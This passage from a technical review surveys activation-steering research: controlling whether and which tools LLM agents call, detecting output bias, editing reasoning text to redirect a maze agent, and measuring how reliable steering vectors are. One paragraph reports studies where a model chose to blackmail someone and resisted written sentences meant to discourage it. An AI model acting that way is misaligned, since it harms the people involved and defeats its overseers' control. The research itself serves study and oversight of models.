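| Qwen3-8B | 18 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.598 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 1.000 | 0.955 | 0.408 |

Qwen3-8B's 18-component core has a perfect score, but random sets recovered 0.977, so the score is not strong evidence of a localized circuit. As in the circuit searches described earlier, a sufficient set need not be the only one. The last column is more informative, showing that replacing the core removes nearly the whole effect in the smallest model but less than half of it in the largest. This suggests that larger models have more ways to produce the call without these components.

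The second search ranked connections between components by their estimated importance to the call, and only the retained connections could carry the signal from the "write" run. The 1,000 highest-ranked connections recovered nothing (−0.005), 10,000 recovered 0.284, and even 100,000 recovered only 0.809. The first 2,000 connections already included all 18 components of the core, but recovery was still zero. The two searches' results differ so much probably because the first test leaves the rest of the network running, so a few inserted outputs are enough to pass the signal to other components, which then produce most of the recovery. The second test prevents this, so it shows how much of the network takes part.

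One vector can still control the result because all this computation adds up in the residual stream at the last prompt position before the model produces its first token. Many components in layers 20 to 23 write to that position. Feed-forward blocks contribute 77.7% of what these layers add along the vector's direction, and attention heads contribute the rest. By layer 24 the state contains the total, as in the earlier example with ten layers. Adding the vector changes that total without changing the components that produced it.

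A further experiment by Gong and colleagues supports this explanation. In "discuss" prompts, they replaced the outputs of all four feed-forward blocks in layers 20–23 at the last position with those from the paired "write" prompts, and the call rate rose from 3% to 95%. They then restored one number at layer 24, the state's position along the vector's direction, to its original value, and the rate fell to 0%. When they instead restored everything except that number, the rate was 99.5%.

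In the reverse experiment, replacing the same outputs on "write" prompts moved the state about three-quarters of the way towards its "discuss" value, but the model still called the tool 93% of the time. The model seems to stop calling the tool only when the state moves nearly all the way. Restoring everything except the one number reduced calls further, to 58%, so the rest of the state also affects the decision.

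Later layers also use several components to read the result. Replacing the output of the feed-forward block in layer 34 produced tool calls on 41% of "discuss" prompts, compared with 100% for the vector at layer 24. The computation is distributed both before and after this state, so intervening on one component at either stage would miss much of the effect.

Attention heads after layer 24 could still have read the verb "discuss" in the prompt and undone the change, but they evidently did not do so strongly enough to matter. With reasoning turned off, the model also had no intermediate text in which to revise the choice before acting.

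### Longer conversations and other models

The coding vector also worked on tasks that involved searching the web, querying a database and sending email. After Gong and colleagues adjusted its length for each task, it started or stopped the call on all 100 test pairs per task, while a random vector changed none. But these prompts had the same structure as the originals, and the two prompts in each pair again differed by only one verb.

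They also tested the original vector in τ²-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. These were much longer, with 5,385 to 15,690 tokens of context, 16 to 43 tools and a history of earlier calls. Subtracting the vector stopped 36.7% of the calls that Qwen3-8B would have made, and adding it induced calls on 70.0% of the turns where the model would have replied in text. With a random vector, these figures were 1.5% and 0%.

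The vector still had a large effect on the marker's score in these conversations, even where it did not change the decision. Subtracting it lowered the score by 5.55 on average, about three-quarters of its effect on the original prompts. Adding it raised the score by 19.42, well over twice its original effect, but 30% of the text replies remained text. Some decisions probably stayed the same because the model initially favours one option much more strongly in real conversations than in prompts where a single verb determines the choice. A stronger vector might change more decisions, but could also disrupt other behaviour.

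Gong and colleagues built a separate vector for each of seven models. The table gives the share of decisions that changed at normal strength. The last column covers requests that imply a task without using an action verb, such as a question or a remark that something is unfinished.

| Model | Other tasks, average | Long conversations: calls stopped | Long conversations: calls induced | Requests without an action verb: calls stopped |
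|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 87.7% | 61.3% | 83.0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 36.7% | 70.0% | 93.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 97.0% | 73.0% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 91.1% | 88.4% | 7.5% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 91.3% | 69.0% | 100% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 100% | 75.0% | 92.0% | 100% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 43.0% | 95.5% | 45.0% | 35.5% |

Steering worked least well overall on Granite, a model from IBM. Its vector changed fewer than half the decisions on other tasks and stopped only about a third of the calls on requests without an action verb. Increasing the vector's strength by half stopped 88.5% of those calls, but a random vector of the same length also stopped 27.5%. Granite's calls in long conversations, however, were among the easiest to stop.

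Success in one direction is therefore a poor predictor of success in the other. In the most extreme example, the vector for Qwen3.5-4B stopped 88.4% of calls but induced only 7.5%, even though the researchers had built it from conversations in the same telecom part of τ²-Bench. Operators would need to test each direction separately.

### Steering which tool the model calls

A model's choice between tools is harder to steer than its choice of whether to call one. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged the model's state at the last prompt token over two or three requests for each tool. Subtracting the average for tool A from the average for tool B gives a vector that should switch a call from A to B. The prompt already contained the start of the call, so the model's next words were the tool's name.

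Wu and colleagues steered eight models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, between all 210 ordered pairs of 15 made-up tools. When they steered at the last layer, using requests they had not used to build the steering vectors, the models produced the target tool's full name in 56–78% of pairs. Without steering, the models named the target in at most 1% of pairs. Random vectors of equal length switched the tool in at most three of the 210 pairs in the models where the researchers tested random vectors at different layers.

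Many of the failures occurred because four of the tools (get_weather, get_news, get_stock_price and get_directions) begin with the same token, "get", and a single intervention at the last layer affects only the next token. If the request is about the weather and the vector steers toward get_news, the model writes "get", as it would have anyway, and then completes the name from the unchanged prompt. Steering therefore cannot switch any of the 12 ordered pairs among these four tools. From each of the other 11 tools, steering can produce "get", but the model then completes the same name whichever of the four was the target. At least three of the four targets therefore fail for each of the 11 tools, which makes 33 more pairs, so at most 210 − 12 − 33 = 165 pairs can be switched.

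The three strongest models switched 161 to 163 of those 165 pairs. When Wu and colleagues gave every tool a name with a different first token, success rose from 56% to 89% in Gemma 3 4B, from 71% to 90% in Qwen 3 4B and from 60% to 77% in Llama 3.1 8B. Much of the apparent weakness in control over the choice came from tool names that shared a first token.

Real tools have this problem too. On new requests involving tools from three collections of real APIs, steering led the eight models to the target tool in 31–53% of trials. In one of these collections, ToolBench, the tools in each subject area share a first token, so steering usually reached the right area but reached the exact tool only about a third of the time. Applying the vector at every generated token raised Qwen 3 4B's successes on ToolBench from 57 to 92 of 150. Steering can also fail between very similar tools whose names begin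 differently. In a small test with four trials per pair of tools, three models each switched from search_web to lookup_online only twice, but switched from a weather tool to a directions tool all four times.

### A changed choice or a more likely word

A steering vector can change which tool a model calls without affecting how the model chooses. It may simply make the target tool's name more likely, as adding a bonus to that word's score would. Comparing the steering vector with a random one doesn't test for this output bias, because a random vector is very unlikely to favour the target's name.

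Wu and colleagues tested for it directly. The model scores each possible next token by comparing the final state with a set of weights for that token. These weights define an output direction, along which a change raises the token's score. The researchers compared the steering vector with an output direction of the same length at different layers. These are the results for Qwen 3 4B, which has 36 layers numbered from 0, on up to 100 pairs:

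| Layer | Steering vector | Output direction | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 23 | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| 28 | 59% | 36% | 0% |
| 32 | 66% | 78% | 0% |
| 35 | 67% | 78% | 0% |

At the last layer, directly raising the score of the tool's name works better than adding the steering vector, so steering there is not evidence that the model's choice changed. At layer 23, adding the output direction that raises this score has no effect, while the steering vector switches almost half the calls. The steering vector must therefore contain something that later layers use to produce the name. Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same reversal.

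The second part of the test removes the output direction from the steering vector. To see why this helps, suppose a state consists of two numbers, and the model scores "search" by the first number alone. Adding (2, 5) at the last layer raises the score by 2, and the 5 has no effect. Now suppose we add the same vector in a middle layer, and a later feed-forward block adds 0.8 times the second number to the first. The score rises by 2 + 4 = 6. Removing the part that raises the score directly leaves (0, 5), which still raises the score by 4 when added in the middle layer but has no effect when added at the last layer.

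Wu and colleagues found this pattern in all three models. In the middle layers where the steering vector had its greatest advantage, steering still produced 92–100% of its switches after they removed the output directions of all 15 tools. At the last layer, at most 2 of 210 pairs still switched. But steering in the middle layers was less effective at the same relative strength. With the original tool names, it switched 35% of pairs in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 60% at the last layer. Steering at the last layer therefore gives more control over the choice but weaker evidence about it.

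*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) addresses the same problem by testing whether a steering effect survives when the answers take a different form. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on agents that begin each step with a heading such as "Reasoning" or "Code". Their vector, which discourages the "Code" heading, still suppressed 70.3% of tool calls in Llama-3.1-8B after they renamed the heading "Action_B". It suppressed 63.9% when the agent wrote its actions in JSON, a structured data format. A vector built from the JSON format suppressed only 15.5% of calls in the original heading format. The effect is therefore more than a bias against the word "Code", but it also depends on the format.

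These are the main signs that a result may be only output bias:

- Steering works near the last layer but not in the middle of the network.
- An output direction of the same length works as well as the steering vector.
- The effect disappears when researchers remove the output direction from the vector.
- The effect disappears when the options get new names or the answer takes a new format.
- Steering cannot switch between options that begin with the same token.
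- Writing the target's first token into the answer by hand has the same effect.

Another measurement makes output bias an unlikely explanation for the effect of the Qwen3-8B tool-call vector. Gong and colleagues converted the states at each layer into token scores, as though each layer were the last. The difference in the call marker's score between "write" and "discuss" prompts first exceeded 1 at layer 27, so the state did not yet strongly favour the marker at layer 24, where they steered. In five of the other six models, the difference had passed 1 well before the steering layer. In the two Qwen3.5 models, they steered at the input to the last of 32 layers. Output bias remains a serious possibility for those five models.

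### Adjustable call rates

An operator may want an agent to call tools somewhat more or less often. In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) built a steering vector for this without writing contrasting prompts. They ranked a few thousand questions by how likely the model was to begin a tool call. Within each type of question, they took the top and bottom 10% and subtracted the average state for the bottom group from the average for the top group. They added the vector at every token position in one layer.

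Before steering, five models called tools on between 7% and 83% of questions. At α = −2, all five stopped calling tools. At α = +2, four called them on every question and Qwen3-4B called them on 82%. The vector changed how often Qwen3-4B called a tool without much affecting which one it chose. At α = +2, all its calls on factual questions were to search, 99% of those on arithmetic were to the calculator, and 90% of those on text and date problems were to Python.

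The vector's effect depended heavily on the layer. In Qwen3-4B, the vector had little effect before layer 7 and worked best in layers 21–24, where increasing the strength steadily increased the tendency to call a tool. In later layers, stronger steering could be less effective. At layer 27, α = −2 lowered the log-probability of the call marker by 11.6, but α = −4 lowered it by only 3.9. Too much strength caused errors even at the best layer. At α = +3, Qwen3-4B began to write malformed calls in one of the three tool settings, and two other models named tools that did not exist when steered strongly.

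To test whether the position along this direction controls the decision by itself, Chen and colleagues tried clamping. Where steering adds the same amount to every state, clamping moves every state to the same value along v:

h + (c − h·u)u

Here u is v scaled to length 1, h·u is the state's current position along u, and c is the chosen value. They set c at various distances from the normal average, measured in standard deviations.

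| Intervention | Qwen3-4B, share of questions with a call | Gemma-4-E4B, share of questions with a call |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Clamp 2 below the average | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Clamp at the average | 0.03 | 0.61 |
| Clamp 2 above the average | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| Clamp 3 above the average | 0.16 | 1.00 |

Clamping reproduced the full range of control in Gemma, but in Qwen3-4B it reached only 0.16, compared with 0.82 for addition. Chen and colleagues suggest that addition preserves the differences between questions, while clamping erases them, and that Qwen3-4B needs those differences as well as the shift along v. A simpler explanation is that clamping may have moved the states too little. If positions along v followed a bell curve and closely matched the ranking of questions, the top and bottom tenths would be about 3.5 standard deviations apart. Adding 2v would then move a state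 by about 7 standard deviations, much further than the largest clamp. Comparing the two interventions at equal average displacement would help test which explanation is right.

The Gemma results also show that removing a direction can itself steer the model. Removal is the same as clamping at c = 0, which is above the normal average in both models, and it raised Gemma's call rate from 0.37 to 0.90. In a separate test, Gemma searched on 95% of questions about obscure subjects and 69% of those about popular ones before the removal. Afterward it searched on 99% and 97%, so it had almost stopped distinguishing the questions that needed a search.

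### Whether the task then succeeds

Most of these experiments measure whether the call switched. Gong and colleagues did not evaluate whether a call used the right tool, had valid arguments or completed the task. In the main experiment by Wu and colleagues, most target tools did not suit the request, so a successful switch was usually a mistake. For example, one switch caused a request to set an alarm for 7am to produce a call for Apple's stock price. The models often adapted the arguments to the new tool, but they did much the same when the researchers simply wrote the new tool's name into the answer.

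The study of adjustable call rates is an exception, because Chen and colleagues let the models run real web searches and scored their answers. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on factual questions rose from 0.29 without searches to 0.56 with about 1.1 searches per question. This is a practical improvement, but the questions came from the 10% with the most obscure subjects, where searching is especially likely to help. Chen and colleagues also compared the steered model with the unsteered one rather than with one steered by a random vector. Adding a prompt that encouraged searching raised accuracy only to 0.58, so steering and prompting may provide much of the same benefit.

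Results were worse in the heading experiments. Chen and colleagues steered agents to call tools less often by adding their vector, and more often by removing its direction from the state. Each cell below gives the average number of calls per question, then accuracy.

| Model and task | Unsteered | Steered to call less | Steered to call more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 1.93, 51.0% | 0.35, 48.3% | 2.25, 48.8% |
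| Mistral-Small, mathematics | 1.55, 76.0% | 0.13, 65.4% | 2.21, 71.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, current information | 2.05, 56.0% | 1.50, 45.0% | 3.87, 44.0% |
| Mistral-Nemo, current information | 1.19, 59.0% | 1.20, 47.0% | 1.87, 45.0% |

Steering removed most of Llama's calls in mathematics but lowered its accuracy by less than three percentage points, so many of those calls were probably unnecessary. Accuracy fell much more on questions about current information, which usually require a search. But lost calls cannot fully explain the declines, because Mistral-Nemo lost 12 points when its number of calls hardly changed, and on both tasks all five models became less accurate whichever way the researchers steered them. The intervention itself probably disrupted the agents' work. Measuring accuracy with a random vector of equal length would help test this.

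## Steering an action that is settled during reasoning

When Qwen3-8B ran with reasoning turned off, its first token determined whether it called a tool, so one vector at one position could control the choice. Many agents write hundreds or thousands of tokens before they act. The decision can form, change and enter the text during that time, so it can persist in more places after an intervention.

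### How written reasoning carries a decision

An agent's written reasoning becomes part of its input and can influence every later token. Text affects the network only through the internal states it produces, but it is harder to override because a word sets the starting vector at its position and so influences every layer there, while an activation edit usually changes one layer at a few positions.

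Steering can also have an effect after it ends, by changing the text the agent writes. If we steer an agent for ten tokens and it writes "up" instead of "left", the word "up" stays in its input after we stop. If steering changes none of the ten tokens, it can affect later ones only through the altered states at those positions, which compete with everything else the agent has read and written.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) show in *Thought Branches* how much a model's written reasoning can influence its answer. They gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, and chose cases where the model gave that answer without mentioning the hint. They then moved its reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no jump at any one sentence, so the hint's influence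 was distributed over the text.

The effects of steering can persist in a similar way. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) found that steering only at the start, often at a single token, could affect how a model formatted its final answer after reasoning. *When Steering Fails in Latent Reasoning* (2026) compared models that reason in words with versions that pass vectors from step to step. At one strength, steering moved the internal states slightly further in the vector-based versions but shifted the output probabilities only 1–5% as much. This fits the idea that words carry the effect forward, although the two versions were also trained differently.

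### Forcing an answer partway through

Researchers can track a decision by stopping the reasoning early. They cut the text after a sentence, add the end-of-reasoning marker and the beginning of an answer, and record the model's answer or the probability it assigns to each option. Repeating this at later cuts gives what *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) calls an answer trajectory.

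Suppose the forced moves at seven cuts are right, right, up, left, up, up, up. The agent first prefers "up" at the third cut, but its preference settles only at the fifth. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction between whether a model can already give the correct answer and whether that answer then stays the same. We can identify the settling point only after the reasoning ends, because the preference might change again before then. The settled answer can also be wrong, as *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) points out.

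A forced answer shows what the model would do if it had to answer at that point. It is not a direct reading of a decision the model has already made. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) notes that the model can draw on the states at all layers over the earlier text and combine them over a few more steps before it answers.

### When the maze agent settles on a move

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues followed GPT-OSS-20B in this way. The agent had to fetch a key in a 9-by-9 maze to unlock a door on the way to the goal. At each step it saw the whole maze but not its earlier moves, wrote a median of 1,480 tokens, and chose left, right, up or down. The researchers forced the agent to choose a move at up to 80 points in each of 1,276 decisions.

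The average probability of the move the agent eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, at a median of 49% of the way through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, the researchers could identify a sentence that concluded in favour of the move the agent made. The preference had settled before that sentence in nearly every case, by a median of 523 tokens.

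That lead is partly due to how the two points were defined. A sentence counted as the conclusion only if no later sentence mentioned a different move, whereas the preference could settle while the agent was still discussing alternatives. Only 37% of decisions settled before the text first mentioned any move as a candidate. A settled preference could also be weak, since in the median decision the probability of the final move stayed above 0.8 only from 65% of the way through the reasoning.

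Some decisions may appear to settle early only because the model favoured that action from the start and its reasoning never changed this. In decisions where it eventually went right, the model already gave "right" an average probability of 0.66 with no reasoning. The corresponding figure for both "up" and "down" was 0.14. Decisions to go right settled at a median of 39% of the way through the reasoning, and decisions to go down at 61%.

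Okcu and colleagues describe the settling as gradual, but *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models often settled on an answer in a single step. Averaging can hide such steps, because sudden jumps at different times average to a smooth curve. However, the six changes of preference suggest that the maze agent often went back and forth. In both studies, the choice usually settled well before the reasoning ended.

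The study's title refers to a comparison between what the agent seems to know and what it does. Probes estimated the state of the maze, and a model fitted to the agent's own moves estimated how much it valued each possible next state. The belief–action gap is

R = (expected value of the best move) − (expected value of the move made)

In an invented example from the paper, going up is worth 3.95 on average, but the agent goes right, which is worth 2.47, leaving a gap of 1.48. In the actual results, reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268, although the probes located the agent less precisely afterwards. But the value model predicted 45% of unseen moves made after reasoning and only 29% of those made without it. The gap tends to be smaller when the model predicts the agent's moves better, so part of the reduction may come from the better fit.

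The researchers also asked the agent directly about nearby walls, the key and the door, and its answers are easier to interpret. In the decisions where they asked these questions, the agent's preferred move changed 682 times, but the correctness of any answer changed at the same time in only 14 cases. In three other cases, the agent had moved in a direction that it correctly reported was blocked by a wall. Correcting an agent's picture of the maze may therefore not be enough to correct its move.

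### Text edits and activation edits side by side

Okcu and colleagues then tried to change the agent's preferred move, forcing an answer immediately after each edit. Most of the activation edits changed at most the last 12 tokens of the reasoning so far. In the main text edit, they added a sentence to request a double-check and name the agent's second choice as the correct move. In another test, they kept the prompt from one decision but replaced its reasoning with part of the reasoning from another decision.

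| Change | Intended move preferred | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Steering direction for a move | 3.6% | 3.6% with a random direction of equal length |
| Low-dimensional part of the state swapped | 0% | |
| Whole state replaced, best tested layer | 20.8% | 25.0% changed to any move |
| One attention or feed-forward block skipped | No intended move | Up to 29.2% changed to any move |
| Sentence naming the second choice | 62.5–100% | 9.6% changed after a neutral sentence |
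| First 90% of another decision's reasoning | 68.9% | 98.5% when prompt and reasoning called for the same move |
| Instruction to disregard mismatched reasoning | 1.0% | 5.8% changed to any move |

The added sentence worked every time when the probability of the agent's eventual move was below 0.7. Its success rate fell to 92.5% for probabilities between 0.7 and 0.85, 90.0% between 0.85 and 0.95, and 62.5% above 0.95. The instruction to disregard the reasoning failed, which shows that the added text has to point to a move.

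Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning text strongly affects the preferred move and that the activation edits they tested do not reliably control it. Both conclusions follow from the results. Concluding that the choice of move is distributed across the network would be a much larger step.

They chose this site because a probe there predicted how decided the agent was, not which move it preferred. They calculated decisiveness as

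decisiveness = 1 − H(π) / log 4

where H(π) is the entropy, or spread, of the probabilities of the four moves. An agent certain to go left scores 1, and so does an agent certain to go right, so the site may be a good place to read the agent's confidence and a poor place to change its direction.

The whole-state replacement suggests that the site does carry some information about the move. Five-sixths of the changes it caused were to the donor's move, compared with about a third expected from undirected disruption. But the sample may have been as small as 24, since 20.8%, 25.0% and 29.2% match 5, 6 and 7 out of 24. Five successes in 24 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 40%.

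The model could also still attend to the maze and hundreds of earlier tokens when it produced its forced answer. Steering with the added sentence was much easier, because the sentence changed every layer at its own positions, named the desired answer, and came immediately before the model had to give one, so the model could just copy the named move. The comparison shows that a strong text edit worked better than several weak activation edits, which is useful to an operator but provides little evidence about where the decision is.

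### Separating a distributed decision from the wrong site

Okcu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no steering direction known to work on this model, so they could not check whether their activation edits could succeed. The added sentence could provide that check. Researchers could write two versions of it that differ only in the move they name, then replace the sentence's states in one run with those from the other. Replacing the states at every layer must work, because the sentence can affect later positions only through them. Researchers could then replace the states at fewer and fewer layers until the edit stops working. If no single layer is enough even here, the failure of single-layer edits elsewhere is weak evidence about how the decision is distributed.

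Further tests could compare pairs of reasoning texts that differ only in a few words, so that their positions line up.

| Experiment | If the site was wrong | If the choice is distributed over token positions |
|---|---|---|
| Use a probe to find where the preferred move is readable, and replace the states there | A small replacement redirects most decisions | Small replacements redirect few decisions at any site |
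| Widen the window from 12 tokens to 50, 200 and all the reasoning | Success jumps when the window reaches certain sentences | Success rises steadily |
| Replace random halves of the reasoning | Success depends on whether the half contains those sentences | Most halves have a similar, partial effect |

The best layer to patch may depend on the token position. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) patched reasoning models at a token in the reasoning that could flip the answer. The patch worked in earlier layers, but its effect faded in later ones, where patches at the final answer tokens began to work instead. A late-layer patch on the reasoning could therefore miss information that had already moved to the answer tokens.

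Researchers could also remove the competing text. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) took the state at one reasoning token and put it at the end of a prompt for the same question, where the model had to answer without reasoning. If a single state from a maze agent's reasoning produced the right move in such a test, that would show that a compact state for the move exists, even though edits to it fail when the full text is present.

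### Whether other studies agree

The closest comparison also uses GPT-OSS-20B. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained probes to predict a yes-or-no answer from the model's state just before reasoning began, then steered along the same direction throughout the response. In this model, steering flipped a negligible share of answers compared with a perpendicular direction of equal length, even on a task where the probe was highly accurate. They suggest that a reasoning model's answer depends more on the text it writes.

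The same method often worked in five models that had no special training for reasoning, but Cox and colleagues acknowledge that they also steered at the tokens of the final answer, so some of the effect may be output bias. They also edited the text of the reasoning. Removing it changed at most 20% of answers for 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, so the models could often answer without it. However, replacing it with misleading reasoning changed 52–78% of answers on one task, spotting anachronisms.

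Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, provide the main counterexample. They used the model's states before reasoning began to compute a direction for calling a tool, and added it throughout the prompt and the response. At the strongest setting, this changed 11–79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether they steered toward or away from a call. An unrelated direction of similar size changed none. On one benchmark, steering Qwen3-4B stopped 49% of its calls and induced calls in 62% of the cases where it would not have made one. With reasoning turned off, the figures were 18% and 29%.

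Reasoning therefore made this model easier to steer, probably because the vector influenced hundreds of tokens and the text written under its influence pushed the decision further. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool changed the volume. The unsteered model explained that it could not play music, while the steered model reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Okcu and colleagues made their edits after the agent had written its reasoning up to the cut, so the edits could not influence that text.

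The results from GPT-OSS-20B may also reflect something particular to that model. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many feed-forward networks. Esakkiraja and colleagues excluded it from their steering tests because they thought this design needed a different technique. Arghal and colleagues' 456 failed patches came from the same model, so these negative results are less independent than they look.

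A single activation edit during reasoning can change what a model writes next. In *VERS* (2026), one network described a model's internal state in words, the researchers edited the description, and another network converted the change into a vector. Adding a vector for doubt once, before an ordinary paragraph, raised the share of next paragraphs that began with doubt from 8.8% to 35.1%. When the model was about to write "Wait", a vector for continuing lowered that share only from 96.5% to 74.2%. The researchers kept the edits weak because at larger strengths even random vectors suppressed doubt.

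Text edits are much less reliable when the model can continue reasoning afterwards. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested nine models by inserting false steps, invented facts and irrelevant text into their reasoning. The models usually recovered and gave the correct answer, though earlier insertions did more harm. The test included only problems that every model had originally solved, which made recovery easier. But a maze agent can also look at the maze again, so many of the moves that Okcu and colleagues redirected might have reverted if the agent had continued reasoning.

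Macar and colleagues found the same weakness in tests where a model could blackmail someone. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail had almost no effect on the final choice. Sentences with similar meanings worked much better when the researchers sampled them repeatedly from the model at the same point, and some removed the behaviour completely. The model seems less likely to correct a sentence it could plausibly have written.

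How much an altered step matters also depends on the task. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, changed one step in the reasoning of Gemma-2-9B and let it continue. Changing numbers led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on easy mathematics problems and 64.5% on hard arithmetic. They also tried to steer whether the model followed the altered step. Steering along a single direction worked no better than using a random one, while an edit along eight directions changed the outcome in 14 of the 57 cases (24.6%) where the model had followed the error. These results are consistent with Okcu and colleagues' finding that a readable state can be hard to control. They also show that the reasoning text does not always control the answer.

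### Finding the settling point and intervening before it

If an operator wants to stop the maze agent from going after a useless key, the evidence favours intervening early and testing both kinds of edit on the same decisions.

1. Run the unedited agent on many mazes with useful and useless keys. Force a move before the reasoning and after every few sentences, and record when the preference settles and when it becomes strong.
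2. Choose several points for intervention, including the start of the reasoning. The settling point of a new decision is unknown while the agent is still writing, so choose points that came before settling in most of the recorded runs. Add a late point for comparison.
3. At each point, build a steering vector from the difference between states that lead towards the key and states that lead elsewhere. Try it at one token, for a few sentences, and for the rest of the reasoning. Stop before the action itself, so that the vector cannot simply favour the word for a move.
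4. At the same points, try a sentence that names the better move, a sentence that gives only the reason ("no door is locked"), and a similar sentence sampled from the agent itself.
5. Compare the vectors with random vectors of equal length, and the sentences with neutral sentences of similar length.
6. Score every edit twice, once by forcing a move immediately and once after the agent finishes reasoning. Sample several continuations each time, and check that the agent still fetches useful keys.
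7. If steering works, move the text written under steering into an unsteered run. If the agent makes the same new move, the text is enough to carry the change. If it returns to its old move, the change also depended on the altered internal states.

If an edit works when the agent must answer immediately but fails after further reasoning, it has changed only a temporary preference. The operator could then repeat the edit later or combine a steering vector with a sentence added to the reasoning. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) found that steering a model's internal states at a written reasoning step could change whether the model used that step to reach its answer. Such a vector might make an agent more likely to act on an added sentence, but the combination would need to be tested on an agent's actions.

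## Measuring how reliable a steering vector is

One steering vector controlled every held-out tool call in Qwen3-8B, while another changed the maze agent's move no more often than a random direction did. Many steering vectors work on some inputs and fail on others. An operator needs to know how often and how a vector fails, and a single success rate leaves out much of this information.

### Five parts of reliability

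A vector can do well on some of these measures and badly on others:

- the average effect on the behaviour across all inputs
- the share of inputs that move the right way
- the share that move the wrong way, called reversals here
- transfer, meaning whether the effect survives new prompts and whether the same method works in other models
- damage to other abilities and behaviours

The first three need a score for each input. Researchers often use questions with two possible answers, one that shows the behaviour (y⁺) and one that does not (y⁻). The model's preference on input x is the difference between its raw scores for the two answers, and the effect of steering is the change in that preference:

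m(x) = score(y⁺) − score(y⁻)

Δm(x) = m_steered(x) − m_unsteered(x)

A reversal is an input for which Δm(x) is below zero. The model gives the wanted answer when m(x) is above zero.

Suppose we steer a model on 100 prompts and get these results:

| Prompts | m before | Effect | m after | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −2 | +3 | +1 | Changes to the wanted one |
| 25 | −4 | +2 | −2 | Stays unwanted |
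| 25 | +0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | Changes to the unwanted one |

The average effect is (50 × 3 + 25 × 2 − 25 × 1)/100 = 1.75, and the number of wanted answers doubles from 25 to 50. But the vector moves a quarter of the prompts the wrong way, and the model now fails on all 25 prompts it used to get right. If effects grow in proportion to strength, making the vector 2.5 times as long raises the number of wanted answers to 75 but pushes those 25 prompts further the wrong way, to −2.

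### Behaviours that resist steering

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked for reversals in 40 datasets, each covering a behaviour such as sycophancy or a preference for immediate rewards. They built a difference-of-means vector for each behaviour in two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B, and applied it at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They measured steerability, the slope of m against strength.

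For every behaviour, the slope varied widely between inputs and was negative for some. For several behaviours, the vector had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half of the inputs. Many behaviours had a median slope close to zero, so the vector did little on a typical input. In some cases, the inputs formed two clusters, one of which had negative slopes.

The answer format explains part of this. Suppose a vector adds 0.4 to the preference for the wanted behaviour and 1 to the preference for the letter A over B. The effect is +1.4 when A is the wanted answer and −0.6 when B is. If each letter is the wanted answer equally often, the average effect is +0.4, but the effect is reversed on half the inputs. Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters in their training data to prevent this, but for some behaviours, which letter or word stood for the wanted answer still explained much of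 the variation. For others, most of the variation remained unexplained.

They also tested whether the vectors transferred to prompts with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Behaviours that were easy to steer with the original prompts were usually easy to steer with the new ones (rank correlations of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen), although the effects were weaker on average. Vectors tended to transfer better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This correlation was weak, but it is a problem for operators, who usually steer a model towards something it does not already do.

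Behaviours that were easy to steer in one model were mostly easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. This leaves open whether a behaviour is itself hard to steer or the examples in its dataset represent it badly.

### Seven ways to build the same vector

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether better training prompts make steering vectors more reliable. They used 36 of these datasets with Llama-2-7B-Chat, building each vector from 250 examples and testing it on 500 others. Each training prompt included one or more of three elements: an answer already filled in, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. This gives seven types of prompt, because the two sides of each pair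 need at least one of these elements to differ.

All seven types had a positive average effect, and none was clearly the best. The effect was reversed for about a third of test inputs overall, and for 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. These figures count even tiny shifts, so many of the reversals would not have changed the model's answer.

Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), extends this work. For the six most steerable behaviours, steering had the opposite of its intended effect on between 9.5% and 22.5% of inputs, depending on the type of prompt. For the six least steerable, this happened on about half of inputs, roughly what we would expect from a vector unrelated to the behaviour.

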